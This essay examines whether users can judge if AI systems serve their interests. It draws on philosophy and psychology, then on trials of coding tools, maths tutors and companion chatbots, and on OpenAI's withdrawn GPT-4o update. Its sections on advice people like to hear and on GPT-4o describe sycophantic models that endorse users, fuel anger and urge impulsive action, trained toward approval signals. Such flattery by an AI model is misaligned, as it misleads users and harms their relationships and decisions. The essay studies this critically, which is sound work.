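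Competitors limit what one company can achieve by holding back a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a capable reasoning model, and after that no American laboratory could decide alone who had access to one. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI announced a rival within 80 days.

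That rival does not refute Mowshowitz, since Anthropic's announcement alone may have spurred OpenAI on, and OpenAI may already have been close. Anthropic has at least tried to reduce how much its releases help others. Fable 5 includes safeguards against its use in advanced machine-learning research that could help train rival frontier models. These safeguards also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and they cannot stop investors and competitors from reacting to the news that such a model exists.

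## How well people can know what serves their own interests

Investigators can count crashes or cyberattacks without asking anyone's opinion, but it is harder for them to tell whether a product is good for the person using it. Developers therefore often rely on users' approval or continued use. Both are good evidence only if people can tell what serves their own interests. Economists use the term "internality" for a harm to oneself that one does not take into account when making a choice. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how often people make such mistakes and whether anyone else could judge their interests better.

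### Mill on experience and permanent choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that ordinary people are usually the best judges of their own interests, because they know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can and care more about the result. When society interferes in purely personal conduct, it will therefore probably interfere wrongly. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let an official seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the official should explain the danger and let him decide.

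In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill accepts that buyers can usually judge everyday goods but cannot always judge something like education, because the people who most need it often want it least. He therefore allows a government to provide schools, but insists that it must never have a monopoly on teaching.

Mill makes another exception for people who decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future. He trusts people's judgement when they base it on actual experience, especially present experience. Their staying in an arrangement is a sign that it suits them only if they are free to leave. Their original agreement is also weak evidence if they did not know what they were agreeing to. Mill thought this applied above all to marriage. He wanted the law to treat permanent commitments with suspicion and to let an impartial authority release people who had good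 reason to leave.

In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill starts from the fact that people are fallible and that most of what they believe is only half true. It is therefore useful for them to hold different opinions, and also to try different ways of life as long as they do not injure others. He calls these trials "experiments of living". His argument requires that people can tell whether a way of life suits them once they have tried it, even if they could not have predicted this, and that they are free to stop if it does not.

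### The reasons people give for their choices

People are often wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

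In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the related words raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the words but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

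Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their choices directly. People infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. The experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life, because the researchers picked situations in which they expected mistakes. However, the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

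*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%), and at most 26% when the researchers included everything they said afterwards. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

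The same group repeated the trick in a supermarket, using jars with a lid at each end and a different jam or tea in each half. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports that 180 shoppers tried two jams and two teas, then tried their favourite of each again. For each shopper, one of these second samples was actually the product they had rejected. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps by the most generous count, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

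These numbers may exaggerate how little people notice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer-based version at the University of Tübingen, in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the researchers swapped 8 of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and picked out many of the others after the researchers explained the trick, which brought the total to 92%. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the trials without a swap, so few of these answers can have been guesses. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised. Nine of the ten people who said nothing during the experiment later explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

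When the researchers used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, participants reported 60% of the swaps immediately and 72% in total. Real blindness therefore seems to occur, but how often depends heavily on the set-up. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. In any trial, a user who does not complain may likewise have noticed a fault and assumed that the designers intended it.

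People do much better at describing how they weigh things they are consciously comparing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights they inferred from the choices. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, agreement averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. Most of the 147 decision scientists who forecast the result for homes guessed too low, and their average guess was 0.44.

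Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to other people and paid them to work out the weights. These observers were less accurate than the choosers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers seem to have known something about themselves that the observers could not infer from their choices.

The two sets of results are compatible. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences on their choices are noticeable and plausible, which is true of the features of a home but not of the order of identical stockings. A person can therefore be right that she values speed more than price and still not realise that she picked a product because it came last on the list.

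### Predicting how it will feel

Choosing well also requires some idea of how the result will feel. People are good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they often overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) calls this the impact bias. In one study, students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy.

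Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons why people mispredict how events will make them feel. When people imagine an event, they focus on it and forget what else will occupy them by then, such as deadlines, friends and car repairs. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will explain a disappointment to themselves and get used to it. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated this second cause in six studies. In one, people who failed to get a job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a team had, because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. They had not expected the number of interviewers to make a difference.

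The errors also affect serious medical decisions. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review, describes a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by 15. They were right that the operation would help, but overestimated the gain by two-thirds.

Outsiders make similar mistakes about other people's lives. In another study in the review, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. Healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis. A healthy official who relied on imagination to decide how much to spend on sparing people dialysis would badly misjudge what it is like.

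Psychologists dispute the size of the bias. Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people may overestimate how long their feelings last, but that earlier research had exaggerated how badly they predict the initial intensity. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that these critics had left out many studies that contradicted them and misclassified others. Part of the disagreement is about which feelings researchers should ask about. A woman may predict quite accurately how she will feel when she thinks about having lost her job, but be wrong about how she will feel in general six months later, when she thinks about it less. The general feeling matters more for most decisions, and there is stronger evidence that people mispredict it.

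### Experiences that change what a person values

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, describes a problem that better forecasts would not solve. Some experiences teach people things they could not learn any other way, such as what a durian tastes like. Others also change what a person cares about most, and Paul's main example is having a first child. Someone who tries to choose by imagining life as a parent cannot know what it will be like, nor can she assume that her present values are the right ones for judging it, since becoming a parent may replace them.

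Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them, multiply that by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that a person deciding whether to become a parent cannot make this estimate. If she relies on surveys of how other parents feel, she bases one of the most personal decisions of her life on statistics about strangers. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

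Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, replies that people can treat their future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. A woman might think there is a 70% chance that she will love being a parent and a 30% chance that she won't, and weigh the two outcomes by those chances. Other people's reports are then ordinary evidence about those chances. This answers the first half of Paul's argument better than the second, because a woman who knew exactly how her values would change would still have to decide whether her present or her future values should count for more.

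Trials help with only some of these cases. A person can taste durian once and never eat it again, but can't become a parent for two weeks and then go back. Looking after someone else's baby for two weeks leaves out most of what changes people when they become parents.

### Wanting only what is available

People's wishes can also shrink to fit their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wishes is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster thought this was wrong, since the fox dislikes the grapes only because it cannot have them.

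Elster objected to only some changes of this kind. It is sensible for a person to deliberately learn to enjoy a life she cannot avoid, and someone who has tried two ways of living may have learned which is better. Elster suggested a way to tell learning from adaptation. Suppose a man who preferred the city moves to the countryside and comes to prefer it. If he has learned something by living in both places, he should still prefer the countryside after moving back. If his preference reverses again, he was probably just adapting to wherever he lived.

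The idea is easy to abuse, because a critic can dismiss almost any preference as adaptive. Elster's test at least requires evidence, which a trial can provide if it keeps the old option open. If a bank closes its telephone line and then asks customers whether they like its automated assistant, some may say they do because they have stopped thinking about calling. The bank would learn more by reopening the line and seeing who uses it.

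### What a better-informed person would want

If people can be wrong about their interests, those interests must be something other than what they currently want. The philosopher Peter Railton gives one well-known account in his 1986 essay *Moral Realism*. He imagines a version of a person who knows everything relevant about herself and her situation. The actual person's interest is whatever this fully informed version would want her to want in her position.

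Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink water or another clear fluid, so doing that is in his interest, even though he has no desire to. Similarly, Mill's man at the bridge would not want to cross if he knew that the bridge was about to collapse.

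This account lets us say that someone has made a mistake without imposing another person's values, because the standard is still what Lonnie himself would want. It also gives experience a role, since Railton thought that Lonnie might happen to drink something clear, feel better, and want it the next time, without ever learning the medical reason.

However, nobody can consult a fully informed version of a person. David Sobel objected in 1994 that such a person may not be possible. To compare all the lives open to her, she would have to know what living each one is like, but living one life could change how she experienced the next. Railton's account is therefore most useful when the person lacks a single fact, as Lonnie does. It gives less guidance about transformative experiences, because gaining the missing information would also change the person.

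### What other people can know

Other people understand some things about us better than we do. The psychologist Simine Vazire tested this in 2010 with 165 people, who rated their own personalities and were each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire then compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which others cannot easily see. Friends were better judges of traits connected with intelligence and creativity, where people are tempted to flatter themselves. Everyone was about equally good at judging visible traits such as talkativeness.

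By the same reasoning, a student is probably the best judge of whether a study tool makes her anxious, while her teacher may be better at judging whether her essays have improved. But the most accurate outsiders in Vazire's study were friends, who knew the participants well. A government or company making one decision for millions of people does not know them that well.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that even a government wiser than any single citizen must know less than all its citizens together. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that it is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can collect it all.

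In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object to paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. They answer economists who use research on human error to justify measures such as taxes on unhealthy food. To set such a tax correctly, an official would have to know what people really want, how large each person's error is, what people already do to control themselves, and how different errors interact. For example, a student may be too easily tempted by television and too worried about her exams. If someone cures only the worry, she may study less than she should.

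Letting people choose for themselves has the greatest advantage over a single rule when people differ widely in whether a product helps them. Suppose a product benefits 60 people in 100 and harms the other 40 by the same amount. An official who knows these figures exactly, but cannot tell the two groups apart, does best by giving it to everyone, which is right for 60 people. If people choose for themselves and are right 70% of the time, the result is right for 70. If a trial raises their accuracy to 85%, it is right for 85. But if the product benefits 95 people in 100, giving it to everyone is right for 95, which is better than individual choice at either level of accuracy.

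The knowledge objection is therefore strongest when people differ and can feel the effects themselves. It is much weaker when a harm is nearly universal and hard to notice, such as slow liver damage from a drug. Researchers who have measured the damage know something that no patient could learn from how she feels. Telling her is often enough, and Mill preferred that to compulsion.

### Trying something before deciding

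These limits on self-knowledge support reversible trials more strongly than they support letting someone else choose. An official who chooses for a stranger must also predict how the stranger will feel, and the dialysis study suggests that this prediction may be poor. A person who tries something can replace part of the prediction with experience. She does not need to know why she likes it, as long as she can tell whether her life is going better. This was Mill's reason for trusting judgements that people base on present experience and can still reverse.

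A trial helps people judge whether a system serves their interests only if they can stop using it without losing much. If leaving means giving up years of saved work, or if everyone else has already switched, staying is weak evidence that they are better off. People also need to reassess later, because first reactions fade. The Happier Lives Institute recommends measuring well-being several times over a long period and asking about people's lives as a whole. Asking about the system itself draws attention to it, which can make its effect seem larger than it is.

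Researchers should also question participants before the trial begins. The transplant patients later remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had reported at the time. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 60 points before an operation and 75 afterwards, but by then remembers the earlier level as 50. She will believe she has gained 25 points when she has gained 15, and without the earlier rating nobody could correct the error.

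Users' judgements after a trial may still be wrong. Researchers can check some of them against measured results, as they have done with people who use AI tools. Which institutions should decide whether a trial may begin is a separate question, particularly when the risks fall on people who did not agree to take part.

### When the trial changes the person judging it

Mill's argument assumes that people can assess an experiment fairly afterwards, but sometimes the experiment itself makes that impossible. One reason is that people make the best of what they cannot change. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with a purchase they cannot return than with one they can, because they work harder to justify it to themselves. The Happier Lives Institute describes a similar result among patients whose surgeons had redirected the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Those whose operation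 was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. Surgeons do not choose between these operations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Approval after a permanent change is therefore weak evidence that the change was a good one. But a reversible trial can understate how satisfied people would be with a permanent change, because people who know they can go back may adapt less. People may also be wrong about why they are happy. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that employees who are transferred to an unpopular place and are happy there may credit some outside power for happiness they produced themselves by adjusting.

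Trying a tool can also make working without it worse than before. Suppose a woman rates her work at 6 out of 10 before she starts using a new tool and at 7 in the first week. A year later, the novelty has gone and she has lost some of her old skill, so she rates her work at 5 with the tool and would rate it at 3 without it. She is right to keep the tool, but she would have been better off never starting. Her decision to keep it shows only that stopping would now be worse.

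People may not notice that they have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who persuaded students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinions. People who are asked after a trial whether it has changed their values may therefore sincerely but mistakenly say no.

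A written record from before the trial and a comparison group that never took part help researchers measure the trial's effects. With random assignment, they can tell whether the trial made participants lose a skill or changed what they say they value, but not whether a change in values was an improvement. If both groups are happy with where they were placed, each is judging by standards that its own experience may have shaped.

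The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 that being glad about a choice afterwards does not prove it was right. A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be unable to wish she had waited, even though waiting would have been better for her and for a child she might have had later. Her gladness is reasonable, but it comes from an attachment she did not have when she decided. A trial can create the same kind of attachment. Someone who wants to guard against this can decide beforehand what result would make her stop, and ask a friend to hold her to it. But by the time that result comes, she may sincerely believe her earlier standard was the mistake.

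## What happens when users' judgement is compared with measured effects

Researchers can test how well people judge an AI system by comparing what users say it did for them with its measured effect. This works best when the benefit is concrete, such as time saved or exam marks. In the studies so far, users have sometimes underestimated the benefit but have more often overestimated it.

### Programmers' estimates of time saved

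The evaluator METR ran the best-known comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were real repairs and improvements to large open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the programmer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI. When allowed to use it, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

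Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39%. The programmers reported their own working times, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later tools. The misjudgement is better established than the slowdown, because even if AI had slowed the programmers by only 2%, their belief in a 20% time saving would have been badly wrong. METR (2025) also considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows programmers down.

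METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original programmers took 18% less time on tasks (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. It believes that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the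 increase.

Users' refusal to work without the tool showed strong approval, but it also made the tool's benefit harder to measure. Developers who want a fair test should therefore compare work with and without the system early in a staged release, while people are still willing to go without it.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on users' own judgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Participants estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

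### Students' estimates of what they learned

A student can finish an exercise with AI help and learn little from it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

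The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a ChatGPT-like chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 | How students thought they had done in the exam |
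|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | About as well as the comparison group |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 | Better than the comparison group |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, but the students who used it did not think they had learned less or done worse. Students with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam, although their scores were about the same as the comparison group's.

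Bastani and colleagues also asked students how many minutes of a half-hour exam they would give up to have the AI's help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot offered over two minutes more than the comparison group, and those who had practised with the tutor offered nearly four minutes more. These offers may have been reasonable, since the AI might well have helped during the exam, but they were not evidence that practising with it had helped.

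The students who used the ordinary chatbot mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. When the researchers asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time, but they concluded that its mistakes mattered less than the students' habit of letting it do the work. A more accurate chatbot might therefore raise practice scores further without helping students learn more.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more favourable result among 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test straight afterwards, those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0%. Nobody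 could use AI in either test.

The difference between the two trials may come from how students used the AI. More than half of the undergraduates with access asked it to explain something. About 9% of those who used it did so only to have it do the work for them. Those students' essays were much better than those of the group without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote unaided a week later. These students were few and chose how to use AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using the same tool more actively, and four of the six raised later test scores.

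Their trial also gave everyone the same amount of time, whereas students at home can use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them.

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had not been allowed AI expected a gain of 25.5 points, 6.5 times the measured effect. Those who had been allowed it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. They had worked with AI and then taken a test without it, which may have made their expectations more realistic. But no student took the same test both ways, so an accurate average does not mean that individual students knew whether AI had helped them.

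Approval and learning sometimes rise together. Gallegos gave university students guidance on how to learn with a course assistant. These students found the assistant more useful than students without the guidance did, and their exam scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), by contrast, students rated general-purpose AI as more helpful than a tutor that only gave recommendations for testing software, but the tests they wrote with the AI did not cover significantly more of the requirements. A developer therefore cannot tell from high ratings alone whether a study tool works.

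### Advice that people like to hear

A chatbot can also please its users by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In a set of online forum cases where readers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

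Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot. They set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions, about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove of them. People who talked to the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that ran this experiment as an A/B test and looked only at those ratings would have found the flattering version better on every measure.

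Nobody in these conversations heard the other side of the quarrel, so some people may have been right not to apologise. But the effect was larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being the person forum readers had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. Their willingness to make amends fell by 21% and 28%. In messages to the other person, half of participants apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with three-quarters after critical advice.

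All three experiments compared flattery with criticism, so they cannot show how either differs from neutral advice. They also took place in the United States, and each lasted only one conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites later work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that repeated exposure to flattering advice can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives.

Users do not seem to recognise the problem easily. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from AI. Those told it came from AI trusted it less, but it influenced their views of the quarrel just as much.

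People can also rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a real donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups.

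### Companions that lose their appeal

Companionship is harder to evaluate because researchers can't score it like an exam and have to rely on what people report about their lives. But they can ask about loneliness or time spent with friends separately from people's opinions of the chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the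 cold ones more so. People did not find the warm versions clearly more helpful at any stage.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as they found it less appealing. They became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. They felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health after the four weeks. Continued use may therefore be a poor sign of benefit, since people can want to keep using something they enjoy less and that does not seem to help them.

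To study loneliness directly, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also spent less time with others. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

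People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, after Fang and colleagues allowed for their initial loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, and some may have talked more because they were becoming lonelier. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to depend on it more emotionally, so high trust is not clearly a good result for a chatbot.

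Users can also underestimate how much an AI companion helps them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session, and that it helped more than they had expected. The analysis covers only people who completed all seven days, and the comparison group also became less lonely during the week.

Users can feel relief after each conversation and still be harmed over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, and the study cannot rule out other causes because it did not use random assignment. Of the 439 who returned,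 108 no longer used chatbots, and a company that surveys only its current users would miss people like them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because trial users had liked it. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals and making the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent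 data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not test for it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

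The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

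About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback restored the old model but could not undo anything people had already done on the new one's advice.

OpenAI had most of what a staged release needs, including a small trial, a comparison group, expert testers and a fast rollback. The trial failed because it measured users' approval of the update rather than its benefit to them. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn users' approval, so approval in the A/B test was a poor check on whether that training had gone wrong.

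OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its written principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

OpenAI then changed its criteria for releases. Its safety review had mainly blocked models that could help malicious users do harm, and had used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. The company promised to treat poor behaviour, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as a reason to stop a launch, based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, and planned to give more weight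 to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment before release.

These changes address the mistake directly, because testers' unease could now stop a release. But they depend on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to stop a release despite good figures. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not focused on how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Testers who do not know what people use a system for may not think to test those uses.

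### Users who would prefer that nobody used it

Even people who perfectly judge how a product affects them may use it while wishing it did not exist. The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using choices that more than 1,000 American college students made about TikTok and Instagram.

The researchers first measured how much students wanted to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, both platforms provided a large benefit. But users would have paid an average of $28 for all students at their university to leave TikTok together, and $10 for all to leave Instagram. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had not existed.

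These students may have understood their own interests, since someone who leaves alone misses what her friends are talking about, but there is less to miss if everyone leaves. Their answers about everyone leaving are less certain because they had never experienced it. Students may also depend on these platforms more than other people do.

The same could happen with an AI system that helps people compete. Suppose an employer interviews the ten best of 100 applicants, and a writing assistant costs each applicant $20. If only one applicant uses it, she may gain an interview. If everyone else uses it, she may lose an interview by refusing. If all 100 use it, there are still only ten interviews, and the applicants have spent $2,000 in total. Each applicant may be right to buy the assistant and still prefer that nobody had it.

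Neither ratings nor a trial that compares individual users can detect this. A developer can ask participants separately whether they want to keep the system for themselves and whether they would want everyone in their school, profession or town to have it. If most people answer yes to the first question and no to the second, their continued use is weak evidence for widening the release.

### Measuring benefit as well as approval

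The simplest improvement is to ask for ratings later. In Kirk and colleagues' study, first impressions overstated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot almost threefold. If the trends had continued linearly, the remaining 4-point advantage would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations. But even later ratings can mislead, because a user who has become attached to a system may keep approving of it when it does her no good.

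Developers should therefore also measure an outcome that matches the system's purpose. If a programmer will always have the tool, they should measure how long the finished work takes with it, including corrections. If a student needs to learn mathematics, they should measure how well she does without the tool rather than while practising with it.

Such trials don't need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in exam scores as large as the one in Turkey, a developer that assigned students individually would need about 410 in each group. A service with 500 million users has five million in a 1% stage, so it could find enough people. Measuring the effects is harder than collecting ratings, which arrive automatically, because somebody has to set an exam, time a task or ask about a quarrel a month later.

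The developer also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the system. Fang and colleagues had no such group. The developer should also follow everyone who started the trial, including those who stopped using the system.

Finally, a developer can ask people again after a period without the system. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Their well-being improved, and afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less than the comparison group did. Some of their earlier attachment may have been habit that they could recognise only after a break.

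An AI developer could pay some users to go without a system for a month, then ask them and a comparison group how much they would want to be paid to give it up for another month. The break has to be long enough for people to find other ways of working, or their answers may mainly reflect the inconvenience of the first few days. The developer would also have to pay enough to recruit people who depend heavily on the system, which METR struggled to do.

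## Who should decide when a deployment widens

Even when a trial measures the right things, somebody still has to decide whether the results justify giving the system to more people. For most AI products, the developer decides, and users then choose whether to use the product. In California, regulators make this decision for driverless cars. A panel of people the system would affect could also decide, or at least have a vote.

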